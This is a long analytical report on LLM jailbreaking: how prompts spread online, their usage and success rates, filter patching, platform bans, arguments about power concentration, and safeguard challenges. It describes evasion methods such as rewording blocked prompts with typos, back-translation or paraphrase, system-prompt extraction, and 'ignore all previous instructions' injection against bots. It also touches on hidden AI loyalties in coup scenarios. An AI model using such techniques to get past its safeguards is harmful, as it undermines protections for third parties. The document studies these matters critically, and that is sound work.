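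Prompts usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, more than three-quarters of new jailbreaks came from the websites. People had begun to publish jailbreaks already combined with a model on sites such as FlowGPT, so visitors no longer had to copy anything. The older forums became places to advertise these services.

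One cluster spread much more slowly. It began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit, apparently because the Discord users had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Shen and colleagues could see this only because the prompts eventually leaked. They searched only Discord servers that were listed in a public directory and had a channel for collecting prompts. Their data would therefore miss any group that kept its methods to itself, and most of the prompts that people tried, found useless and never posted.

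### What users copied

Chat logs fill part of that gap because they include failed attempts. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations recorded and published. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they gathered about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses. Many of the jailbreaks in these conversations were exact copies of prompts circulating online, and the researchers counted uses of the seven most prominent.

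| Prompt | Times used | Users | Uses per user | Replies flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

DAN had the most users, but they used it only about four times each. The three prompts with openly erotic names account for two-thirds of all uses, and a small number of people used them repeatedly, more as a regular tool than to show off.

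Zhao and colleagues treat the last column as the success rate, but it is a limited measure because they counted a jailbreak as successful only if automatic tools flagged the reply as toxic. An explicit story would count, but calm, polite instructions for committing fraud probably would not. DAN's low rate may therefore partly reflect what people asked it for.

The seven prompts had at most about 1,300 users in total, or 0.6% of the addresses in the logs. In the British survey, a quarter of weekly users said they had tried to get past a refusal. The figures measure different things, since the survey's definition was very broad and the logs cover only seven prompts on one service. But the size of the gap suggests that most people who push back against a refusal do it in their own words, and that only a small minority look for a ready-made jailbreak.

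The people in the logs were not typical ChatGPT users either. They had chosen a free service that required no account, which would suit anyone who wanted explicit material without their name attached or who worried about losing an account. But they knew the researchers would publish what they typed, which must have put off some people with something to hide.

### Patching, and the return of reworded prompts

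Shen and colleagues tested how well posted jailbreaks worked on six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the open-weight models ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna. Newer models have since replaced all six. The researchers took 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's rules forbade and had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each. They picked five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters and tried every prompt with every question five times, which produced 107,250 samples.

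GPT-3.5 answered 69% of the questions with a jailbreak and 41% without one. It rarely refused questions on some of the "forbidden" subjects even without a jailbreak, answering 97% of those about political lobbying. The effect of jailbreaking was much clearer for illegal activity, where the share of questions answered rose from 5% to 52%.

Yu and colleagues found much lower success rates when they tested 448 posted prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Depending on the type of prompt, the models responded without refusing only 20% to 29% of the time, even though the researchers excluded prompts that forum users had voted down and counted vague, useless replies as successes. The two teams asked different questions, so neither result is a general success rate for jailbreaks of that period.

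Five of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested were far better than the rest, working more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. The main tests used versions of the models from March 2023, which OpenAI had kept available to developers, so the results don't reflect later fixes or show that the prompt had kept working on the current ChatGPT for all that time. The researchers tested later versions of GPT-3.5 separately and found the June 2023 version almost as easy to jailbreak as the one from March.

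In the November version, the average success rate of the prompts from large clusters fell from 67% to 10%, and the best prompt's fell from almost 100% to 48%. The model still answered about 42% of the forbidden questions when the researchers asked them directly, so it had not become more cautious in general. But it refused even to add 1 and 1 if the question came with one of the blocked jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves.

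People can try to get past a safeguard that recognises particular prompts by rewording them. The researchers tested this by adding typing errors, translating the prompts into Chinese and back, or having another model paraphrase them. The average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, and the best prompt reached 86%. They usually needed fewer than ten rewordings of a prompt to beat its original score. The November update was therefore effective against people who pasted in an old prompt, but much less effective against people who edited it first.

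Obscurity also helped prompts keep working. Three prompts from the small clusters, two of them from Discord, still worked unchanged more than 80% of the time on the November version. Posting a method widely gives it to more users but also makes it easier for the company to find, which is presumably why the Discord users wanted to keep theirs quiet.

Companies now look for published methods more systematically. One stated aim of Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, is to provide a single legitimate channel for reports of "publicly available jailbreaks". Anthropic can also train a classifier to block a reported method. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked one such method in over 99% of cases, after the method had led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. That figure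 applies to the method as reported, and the 2023 tests are a reason to ask how well the classifier blocks altered versions.

### Whether it is an arms race

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, argue that jailbreaks have not grown steadily more elaborate. Such growth might be expected if companies keep patching and users keep rewording. They combined six public datasets containing 2.2 million conversations. Nearly 90% came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large logs of ordinary use. The smaller datasets included conversations from two DEF CON hacker conferences and from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats.

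They sorted the conversations with software that scores how toxic a text is. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's messages were toxic, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's were. This gave them 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures, about 5% of all conversations. They then sampled about 104,000 conversations, balanced as far as possible across datasets and types. They measured the complexity of the users' messages in a dozen ways, including length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, how far the text could be compressed and how well a small language model could predict it.

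Jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary messages. Creo and colleagues found even a small difference in only three of 36 comparisons, and the largest was in length. They measured differences with Cliff's delta. For length, this is the chance that a random successful jailbreak is longer than a random ordinary message, minus the chance that it is shorter, and it came to 0.20. Ignoring ties, the jailbreak was longer in about 60% of random pairs, against the 50% expected if there were no difference.

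Users' messages also did not become more complex over time. The chatbots' replies became markedly less toxic in June 2023 and stayed that way. Creo and colleagues attribute this to model updates. They conclude that there is no escalating arms race. In their view, human ingenuity limits how elaborate everyday jailbreaks become, while defences continue to improve. They worry that academics could upset this balance by publishing more sophisticated attacks that laypeople could copy.

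The study's main weakness is its definition of a jailbreak, which includes insulting a chatbot and getting a rude reply but excludes using a long, polite prompt to obtain working ransomware. Many real jailbreaks must therefore be in the ordinary group, and many conversations in the jailbreak groups involved no attempt to get around the chatbot's restrictions. This mixing would make the groups look alike even if real jailbreaks were quite distinctive.

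The 2.2 million conversations provide limited evidence about change over time, because only WildChat had dated records covering a long enough period. The trend therefore comes from a single service over about a year, ending in spring 2024. It also conflicts with Shen and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks posted on the forums grew longer during 2023. Those jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one and a half times the length of other shared prompts. They were longest in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updated models.

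Both findings could be right, since the prompts that enthusiasts publish can grow longer while most users' messages stay the same length. The evidence that longer prompts worked better is mixed. Yu and colleagues found a modest link between length and success on ChatGPT, but Shen and colleagues found none distinguishable from chance.

Creo and colleagues are probably right that everyday users were not becoming steadily more sophisticated, but an arms race can continue without that. In Shen and colleagues' tests, adding a few typing errors to a blocked prompt made it work more often without making it any cleverer. Users and companies can keep responding to each other for years, with each new version about as complicated as the last.

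### Where the communities went

r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it in 2023. When Reddit banned the forum on 18 December 2025, it had more than 229,000, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Most of them were probably readers. In the 2023 data, only 183 accounts had posted the jailbreaks that the researchers collected there, fewer than 2% of the members at the time.

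Reddit gave little explanation for the ban beyond a notice on the forum's page citing a rule against interfering with the normal use of the site. WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* describes how a user of the forum posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini. Someone replied with a fake image that did so. Reddit deleted both posts after WIRED asked about them, but it cited a different rule, against intimate images made without consent. It is unclear whether such posts led to the ban.

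X also changed its terms, effective 15 January 2026, to forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection intended to override safety controls. Users who break the rule can lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb also reports that the code-sharing site GitHub was removing collections of jailbreaks, though it doesn't say which ones. PiunikaWeb says this looks like a coordinated effort by the major platforms but offers no evidence that they worked together.

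The forum's users began moving to Discord and to decentralised platforms, which no single company can moderate. The ban probably makes it harder for a casual visitor to find a working jailbreak by chance, but it also makes the activity harder to study and for AI companies to monitor. No count exists of how many of the 229,000 moved and how many lost interest.

Some groups were never on Reddit. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make sexual images of real people without their consent, found 4chan users discussing jailbroken general-purpose models as well as altered open-weight ones. They used one thread at a time and started a new one whenever it reached the site's post limit. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* links to a 404 Media report on another such group, which targeted Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

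People trade jailbreaks on criminal forums, or at least claims about them. The security company ZeroFox, which monitors such forums, quotes a user in *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) who said that Telegram channels and bots were selling cheap jailbreak prompts. In June 2026, one person on Telegram claimed to have jailbreaks for almost every major model. In March, someone on a Russian-language forum had shared methods said to work on Claude Opus, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Russian Hacker Jailbreaks Claude to Turn into an AI-Powered Penetration Testing Platform* (2026). Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and ZeroFox, which sells protection against such threats, did not report testing any of the jailbreaks. Its report is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how many of the products work.

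### Amateurs and the newest models

Amateurs were still finding ways around image safeguards at the end of 2025. The Star (2025), summarizing WIRED's investigation, reported that Reddit users were exchanging prompts that got Google's Gemini to change the clothing in photos of women. Neither article describes how much skill these methods took, but the people using them were ordinary members of a public forum.

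Professionals made most of the discoveries on record for 2026. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, found a prompt that made ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.4, produce gory and sexual images. The company reported it, but small changes to the wording still produced such images, according to the BBC's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. In July, Mindgard told Axios that the jailbreak also worked on Grok. Axios saw the prompt and considered it relatively simple (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). An amateur could perhaps have found a similar prompt, but this case does not show that any did.

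Some people have also jailbroken the most heavily guarded text models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, noted that people quickly got past that model's restrictions. Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity researcher did so in under 48 hours. ZeroFox found a forum user who claimed to have done it within a day and posted a file with the method, but ZeroFox did not confirm that the method worked. None of these accounts shows a beginner defeating the safeguards unaided.

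Beginners may still find narrow jailbreaks that nobody has documented. They have little reason to publicise a small success, and companies hold the logs that would reveal it. The 92-person experiment does not show whether beginners can do this with newer models, because its participants only had to get GPT-3.5 to comply, whereas a user of Fable 5 also has to get past its classifiers. But beginners can use a specialist's method as soon as someone posts it, so the number of people who can jailbreak a new model depends more on how long a published method keeps working than on how many people could invent one.

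## Does breaking closed models counter concentrated control?

Some people who publish jailbreaks believe that they are taking power away from the few companies that control the strongest AI models. They rarely set out the whole argument, but what jailbreakers and critics of the companies have said amounts to this:

1. A few companies, and governments that can direct them, decide what the strongest models will do and for whom.
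2. The companies give less restricted versions to partners they choose.
3. Such unequal access gives the companies, their partners and governments power that nobody else can easily check.
4. Jailbreaks spread that access to ordinary people.
5. Public jailbreaking therefore counters the concentration of power.

Many people with no interest in jailbreaking also worry about concentrated power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, lists it as a risk. One expert imagined the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government that uses it for surveillance. Other comments concerned the weight of AI companies in the American stock market and the danger that poorer countries will fall behind those that own the infrastructure. These worries are about data, money and hardware, whereas a jailbreak only gets round refusals.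 The case for jailbreaking as a counter to concentrated power therefore depends on whether getting answers that a chatbot would otherwise refuse to give provides people with any real power.

### Who decides what the strongest models do

Few firms can pay for the chips, data centres, electricity and engineers that a leading model requires. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how their advantage grows as computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more computing power. Researchers without these resources can study smaller models but may be unable to check what a company says about its largest. In September 2026 the four highest-ranked models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis were all closed, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

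Governments can overrule these companies. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored them on 1 July, according to instructions for Claude that Willison reproduced. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that the US government opposed Anthropic's pledge to give more companies access to Mythos, its less restricted model.

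However, nobody controls the whole field. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) traces control from the model to the computers, the application and the place of use, often across borders. An agreement among the leading companies does not bind other developers. Companies and governments decide what each closed model will answer, but they have much less control over what people can do with AI as a whole.

### Access for chosen partners

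The companies openly treat some customers differently. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to "a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers". It did so in collaboration with the US government through Project Glasswing, a programme for selected partners. OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted access to its models for computer security only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

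Access has widened since then. Organisations that work on computer security or biomedical research can apply for the newer Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At the end of November, the company also offered it to security teams in American public bodies (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026). Organisations that do general software or office work still cannot apply, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

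Axios reports that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write a working attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. Starting with chosen partners makes sense because the people who maintain widely used software can then use such a tool to fix flaws before attackers find them. But the company and the government decide who counts as a defender, and those they turn down have few ways to object.

Some of the resentment is about money. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a 'Permanent Underclass'*, described fears that rich organisations would get the best AI while everyone else got weaker versions. One user joked that the underclass now had a start date, 23 June, when Anthropic planned to begin charging for Fable 5 by usage. Yet Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both cost $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, so approval, not price, determines who can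 use Mythos rather than Fable. A jailbreak does not help people who cannot afford either model. Wright also thinks that a shortage of computing power probably mattered at least as much as safety in Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back. If that is right, Anthropic could not have given Mythos to everyone.

### Whether unequal access creates unchecked power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe this danger in detail. Anyone who wants to seize a country normally needs help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this check, even in an established democracy. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI project could build systems with a loyalty that stays hidden during testing.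 A few people could also use exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design to gain power before anyone else could respond.

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* applies this reasoning to Anthropic's Mythos model. If Mythos lets a small group with less expertise attack vital computer systems, a coup needs fewer conspirators. Glasswing's partners include Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google and JPMorgan Chase. These companies run some of the most valuable of these systems and have privileged access to the model.

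But Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that surpasses people in far more than computer security, and one of their remedies is to share strong systems among several independent parties. Glasswing partly does this. It excludes the public, but it gives Anthropic's partners access to the model, and some of them are its competitors.

People inside an AI company have a greater advantage than its partners, because they can use models that nobody outside has seen. A public jailbreak cannot spread access to those models, since outsiders cannot send them prompts. It would also do little about secret loyalties. Someone probing a chatbot might find one by luck, but whoever built it in could limit it to a version the public never uses, such as a military one.

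A jailbreak could even help someone to seize power. Davidson and colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against such misuse, including by training models to refuse to help with a coup. An official who could use a government's AI system but wasn't authorised to retrain it might use a published jailbreak to get past that refusal. Unequal access is a serious concern for the future, but jailbreaks do nothing about its most dangerous forms and weaken one of the defences against it.

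### What a jailbreak gives and what the company keeps

The claim that jailbreaks spread access is most convincing for models such as Fable. Because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, a method that got round all of Fable's safeguards would give the public much of what the partners have, without anyone needing to steal or build a model.

A jailbreak gives the user answers for as long as it works, which can be a long time. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that no company had ever fully patched one of Pliny's jailbreaks, and that "a few retries or a couple of word changes" would restore one that seemed to have stopped working. Tests by Shen and colleagues partly support this. Many blocked prompts worked again after rewording, although less often than before the update.

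A jailbreak gets the user forbidden answers, but the company still controls the model. It keeps the weights, so the user cannot copy the model, retrain it or run it elsewhere. *Behold Mythos!* lists the number of parameters, architecture, training data and training methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and getting a forbidden answer does not reveal them. The company also sets the price, which jailbreakers pay too, and decides how to train the next version. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, everyone lost access, including people with a working jailbreak.

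Anthropic also stores all traffic on these models for 30 days, even for customers with earlier agreements that it would store nothing, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026). Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned business customers that safety monitoring and possible government access to their data had become closely connected. Someone who jailbreaks Fable to learn what a government would rather hide therefore leaves a record that the government may be able to compel Anthropic to hand over.

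*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that promises to "democratize" AI usually mean that more people and businesses can use a system, while its owner leases out access and keeps control. Jailbreaking lets people use the system in ways the owner forbids, but the system still belongs to the owner.

Publishing a jailbreak may be good for security, but it may even strengthen the owner's control rather than weaken it, because the company can use the jailbreak to train a better classifier. Pliny said that jailbreakers were in a way "helping do their job for them".

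What people do with the access also matters. In the chat logs that Zhao and colleagues collected, few users tried a well-known jailbreak, and most of those attempts used prompts with erotic names. People are entitled to want erotic stories, but generating them doesn't seem to limit a company's power.

### Showing that the safeguards are weak

A jailbreaker can reply that a jailbreak is valuable because it shows the public how little the safeguards achieve, not because of the answers it produces. The notes to the Latent Space interview describe safeguards as "security theater", meaning measures that look protective without protecting anyone. On this view, a jailbreak is still valuable even if it stops working the next day.

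Jailbreaking is easier to defend as a check on companies' claims about their safeguards than as a way to widen access. The public mostly has to rely on companies' own accounts of those safeguards, and a successful jailbreak provides independent evidence, which remains useful after the flaw is patched. But it shows only that determined users can get forbidden answers. The company may still control who can use the model, at what price and on what terms, which is the power that jailbreakers say they want to counter.

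People who learn that safeguards are weak may also want stronger ones. In June 2026, a report of a jailbreak led the US government to impose the export controls on Fable 5 (Mike Masnick, Techdirt, 2026), and the public lost access to the model for nearly three weeks. This is only one case, but jailbreakers who want restrictions removed cannot count on the public or the government to draw the same conclusion.

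### Whether refusals censor users

After listening to an interview with Pliny, Downes (2025), in *elder-plinius*, asked whether safeguards censor the people who use AI as well as the AI and, if so, what part governments, educational institutions and the public should have in shaping those safeguards. Pliny goes further and gives freedom of information as a reason to remove them. In 2023, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* compared chatbots to public libraries, which also have to decide whether to offer potentially dangerous books to everyone or to no one. The reader thought most librarians would choose everyone.

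Censorship usually means that an authority stops people from telling one another things. When a chatbot refuses a request, the person can still look elsewhere, so the refusal is more like a bookshop declining to stock a book than a ban on it. The difference shrinks if a few companies supply all the best models and they all refuse the same requests. It nearly disappears if a government tells them what to refuse. If every leading chatbot refused to discuss a minister's corruption because of a government order, that would be censorship.

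The comparison with libraries works well for facts that anyone can find in a textbook, such as the basic biology that Fable 5 would not discuss at its launch. Refusing to supply those facts protects nobody. The comparison works less well for things the newest models can do that a book cannot, such as writing an attack on a particular program, testing it and correcting the mistakes.

Complaints about censorship therefore support narrowing the rules and giving people outside the companies a say in writing them, but not a universal jailbreak, which removes useful refusals along with pointless ones.

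### Exposing hidden instructions

Companies also steer chatbots with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message and normally hidden from the user. Pliny runs a public collection of these prompts, *CL4R1T4S* (Pliny, 2025), and argues in its introduction that they determine what a chatbot cannot say, which character it must play and which political assumptions it starts from. Because so many people now rely on chatbots, Pliny thinks the hidden text can affect what the public believes: "In order to trust the output, one must understand the input." Pliny invites people to extract or leak more prompts and to record the model and date.

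This is the jailbreakers' most persuasive claim. Users have an interest in knowing whether a company has told a chatbot to favour a politician or its own products, and revealing such an instruction is unlikely to hurt anyone else. Anthropic has accepted part of the case and publishes the system prompts for Claude, which ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* described as a rare move in the industry. The 2026 prompt that Willison reproduced tells Claude to confirm the suspension of Fable 5 if someone asks. Users would want to know if a company had instead told its chatbot to deny such an event.

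A leaked prompt is less reliable than a published one, because a language model asked for its instructions can invent plausible text. Outsiders can compare several extractions, but only the company can confirm the wording. The system prompt is also only one influence on a chatbot's answers. A political bias could just as easily come from the training examples, and a classifier may follow rules that aren't in the prompt. Users would learn more if companies published all these rules. Leaks would then be useful mainly for catching companies whose published rules differ from the ones they use.

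### Open-weight models at the end of 2026

Open-weight models already give people much of what jailbreakers promise, and the developer cannot take back downloaded copies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes these models from fully open-source ones, which also come with the training data and code needed to reproduce or study them. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its data. A Swiss public consortium, however, has released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

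Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long people wait for an open equivalent of a closed model. For each open-weight model, he found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Amazon released Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on 1 December. It matched the score that Fable 5 had reached at its launch in June.

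By that measure, anyone can now download a model about as capable as the one that Anthropic had to suspend six months ago. But the comparison may understate Fable 5's lead over Ergo. Mozilla notes that another index from the same testing firm scores Fable 5 as customers receive it, with a weaker model answering the blocked requests. If Raschka's index does the same, Fable 5 itself is more capable than its score indicates. Even with a similar overall score, Ergo may be weaker in the subjects that Anthropic restricts.

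Other researchers have measured the lag in different ways. Epoch AI, a research organisation, averaged it on its own general index from January 2026. Mozilla measured it by the length of the tasks models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, considered only computer security, where GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai was the strongest open-weight model. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests, nine with public questions and eight with private ones.

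| Measurement | What it covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open-weight model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | about 4.4 months |
| Barry | Computer security | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
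| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

Developers can train a model on public test questions, sometimes by accident, so the longer lag on private tests may be more accurate. All these figures are also measured from a closed model's release, and Raschka points out that companies may have had equally strong models in private for some time before that.

Open weights do not end the concentration of power. Large companies train most of the strong open-weight models and can stop releasing them, and few households own the hardware to run the biggest. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes open models as stuck in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep getting better at more valuable tasks that people will pay for. Even so, several firms can host the same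 open model, so a customer refused by one can go to another.

Open-weight models weaken both the case for jailbreaking and the case against it. If an open-weight model can do a task, people don't need to jailbreak a closed one to do it, and a jailbreak gives criminals little that is new. Most of the benefit and harm of jailbreaking comes from what closed models can do that open ones cannot yet. The notes to the Latent Space interview call it futile to restrict closed models when open ones are "right behind". But the closer the open models are, the less a jailbreak does to spread access. Anyone who argues that the remaining lead is important enough to share must accept that sharing it could also help people do serious harm.

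### Whether defenders need what attackers will get anyway

Pliny defends public jailbreaking by saying that "offense is the best defense", since people can fix only the flaws that somebody has found. Schneier made a related argument in 2023, after researchers had used open models to develop attacks that also worked on closed chatbots. He feared that people would cite this research as a reason to oppose open source, which he called "a terrible argument" because studying open systems was essential to learning how to protect closed ones. He was defending open models, not the publication of jailbreaks for closed ones.

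Attackers have capable tools. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A defender whose chatbot refuses to write a test attack is at a disadvantage against an attacker with such a model.

A jailbreak is a poor solution for this defender, because it may stop working halfway through a job and the defender may lose their account for using it. The defender can run GLM-5.3 too, or apply for vetted access to a stronger model. Vetting leaves out some volunteers who maintain important software, because they have no organisation to apply for them. The companies could fix this by accepting individuals.

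The argument that attackers will get an ability anyway also leaves out timing. If defenders have the ability six months before attackers do, they can use that time to find and fix flaws, but publishing a jailbreak gives it to both sides on the same day.

### Risks to other people, and tighter control

Anyone who reads a published jailbreak can use it, including people who want to do harm. Their victims have usually never heard of the jailbreak and have not agreed to the risk. AI companies also release models without asking the public, and jailbreakers can fairly criticize them for it. But people object to concentrated control because it lets a few people make decisions for everyone without answering to anyone. Someone who anonymously publishes a universal jailbreak for a very capable model is making that kind of decision, and is harder to hold accountable than a company, which can be sued,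 regulated or questioned in public.

This objection is strongest when the jailbreak helps with computer attacks or biological weapons, where one reader could harm a great many people, and much weaker when it only yields explicit song lyrics or a system prompt.

Jailbreaks may also lead companies to watch their users more closely. Anthropic stores all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect jailbreaks that unfold over several requests, according to the trade publication VKTR. Customers who have never tried a jailbreak have lost some privacy partly because other people have tried them. Anthropic gave other reasons too, including detecting complex attacks and reducing false refusals, so it might have kept the logs anyway.

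Public jailbreaking could lead to identity checks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes making access narrower and more conditional as models become more capable. People could use deliberately limited models anonymously, but they would have to register and identify themselves to use stronger ones. Only vetted organisations could use the strongest, under monitoring. The argument for such a system is based on the dangers of the models themselves, but it becomes easier to make each time somebody shows that a company cannot stop anonymous users from getting dangerous answers.

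Users still end up with less freedom than they had before, even if companies are to blame for releasing models they could not control, as jailbreakers can argue.

### Jailbreaks compared with other routes

People who want wider access, or a check on those who control it, have at least four alternatives to jailbreaking.

| Route | Who gains access | Who can revoke it | Who answers for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
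| Public jailbreak | Anyone who finds a method while it works | The company, by patching it, banning the user or withdrawing the model | The user, if anyone can identify them; the publisher is often anonymous |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware or a willing host | Nobody, once copies are in circulation | Mainly the user; the developer has no logs of private use |
| Vetted access | Approved professionals and organisations | The company or a government | The approved organisation, and the company that approved it |
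| Published rules | Nobody directly, but everyone can see what the company restricts | The company, by changing the rules or ceasing to publish | The company answers for the rules |
| Appeals against refusals | People whose requests a reviewer finds acceptable | The company or the reviewer | The person who appealed, and whoever allowed the request |

Only open weights give people lasting control over a model. This also makes mistakes more serious, because a developer who discovers a dangerous ability after releasing the weights cannot withdraw them.

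Vetted access is better suited to the most dangerous abilities, but it leaves the choice of users with the companies and governments whose power is in question. *Who Can Say No?* suggests checking them with a public register of decisions about advanced AI systems, in which officials could keep an entry's content secret but not its existence. A similar register for Mythos could list who applied, who received access and why the company turned others down. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* mentions a stronger check, an international body modelled on the one that inspects nuclear programmes, but says current politics favour an arms race instead.

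Appeals would help people whom vetting overlooks, such as a novelist or a student with a harmless question. Few would wait days for a chatbot's answer, so appeals could not fix most false refusals one at a time. A run of successful appeals on one subject would be more useful, because it would show that the rule was wrong. The company would then have to change it, as Anthropic did when it retrained its biology classifier in August 2026. A reviewer from outside the company would give users more reason to trust the result.

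Jailbreaking's one advantage over all of these is that it requires nobody's permission. That would matter a great deal if governments banned open-weight models and ordered companies to hide information from the public. But in late 2026 most users can download a model a few months behind the best, and a jailbreak gets them some extra answers but no more say over the companies.

### Turning a propaganda bot against its owner

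Jailbreaking looks quite different when someone is using the model to deceive the user. In *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) consider social media accounts that pose as ordinary people but use a language model to spread propaganda. A user who suspects such an account replies by telling it to ignore its earlier instructions and do something silly. In their example, an account that had been posting Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine responded with a cupcake recipe.

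Day and colleagues call this jailbreaking, but it is closer to prompt injection because an outsider is overriding instructions that the account's owner gave the model. The user wants only one public reply absurd enough to suggest that the account is automated, not a dangerous answer or lasting access to anything. If a person turns out to be running the account, the user has caused only some confusion. Most objections to publishing jailbreaks therefore do not apply here.

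There is little evidence that the trick works. The cupcake exchange comes from an unverified screenshot, and Day and colleagues did not test how often the trick succeeds. A person could also post a recipe as a joke. Day and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem. Newer models may ignore the instruction, in which case a bot would pass the test and readers would trust it more than before. They do not consider the practice a substitute for action by governments and social media companies.

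## How long safeguards hold: public challenges and expert tests

Since early 2025, the best-guarded chatbots have become much harder to jailbreak on the most dangerous subjects, but skilled testers still succeed, sometimes within hours. The evidence comes from contests and invited experts, who record whether a jailbreak worked and how much effort it took. Developers publish many of these results themselves, and a claim such as "1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" is weaker evidence than it sounds.

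### Anthropic's challenge of 2025

Anthropic first tested its classifiers in private. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-month bug bounty on a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could win up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all of them. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation to be practical.

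Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing power. It ran 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts against Claude with and without the new classifiers, and the share that worked fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers increased the computing power required by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to break this version. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. On 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. The same number of people passed the first level, so the count apparently excludes anyone who tried but didn't pass it.

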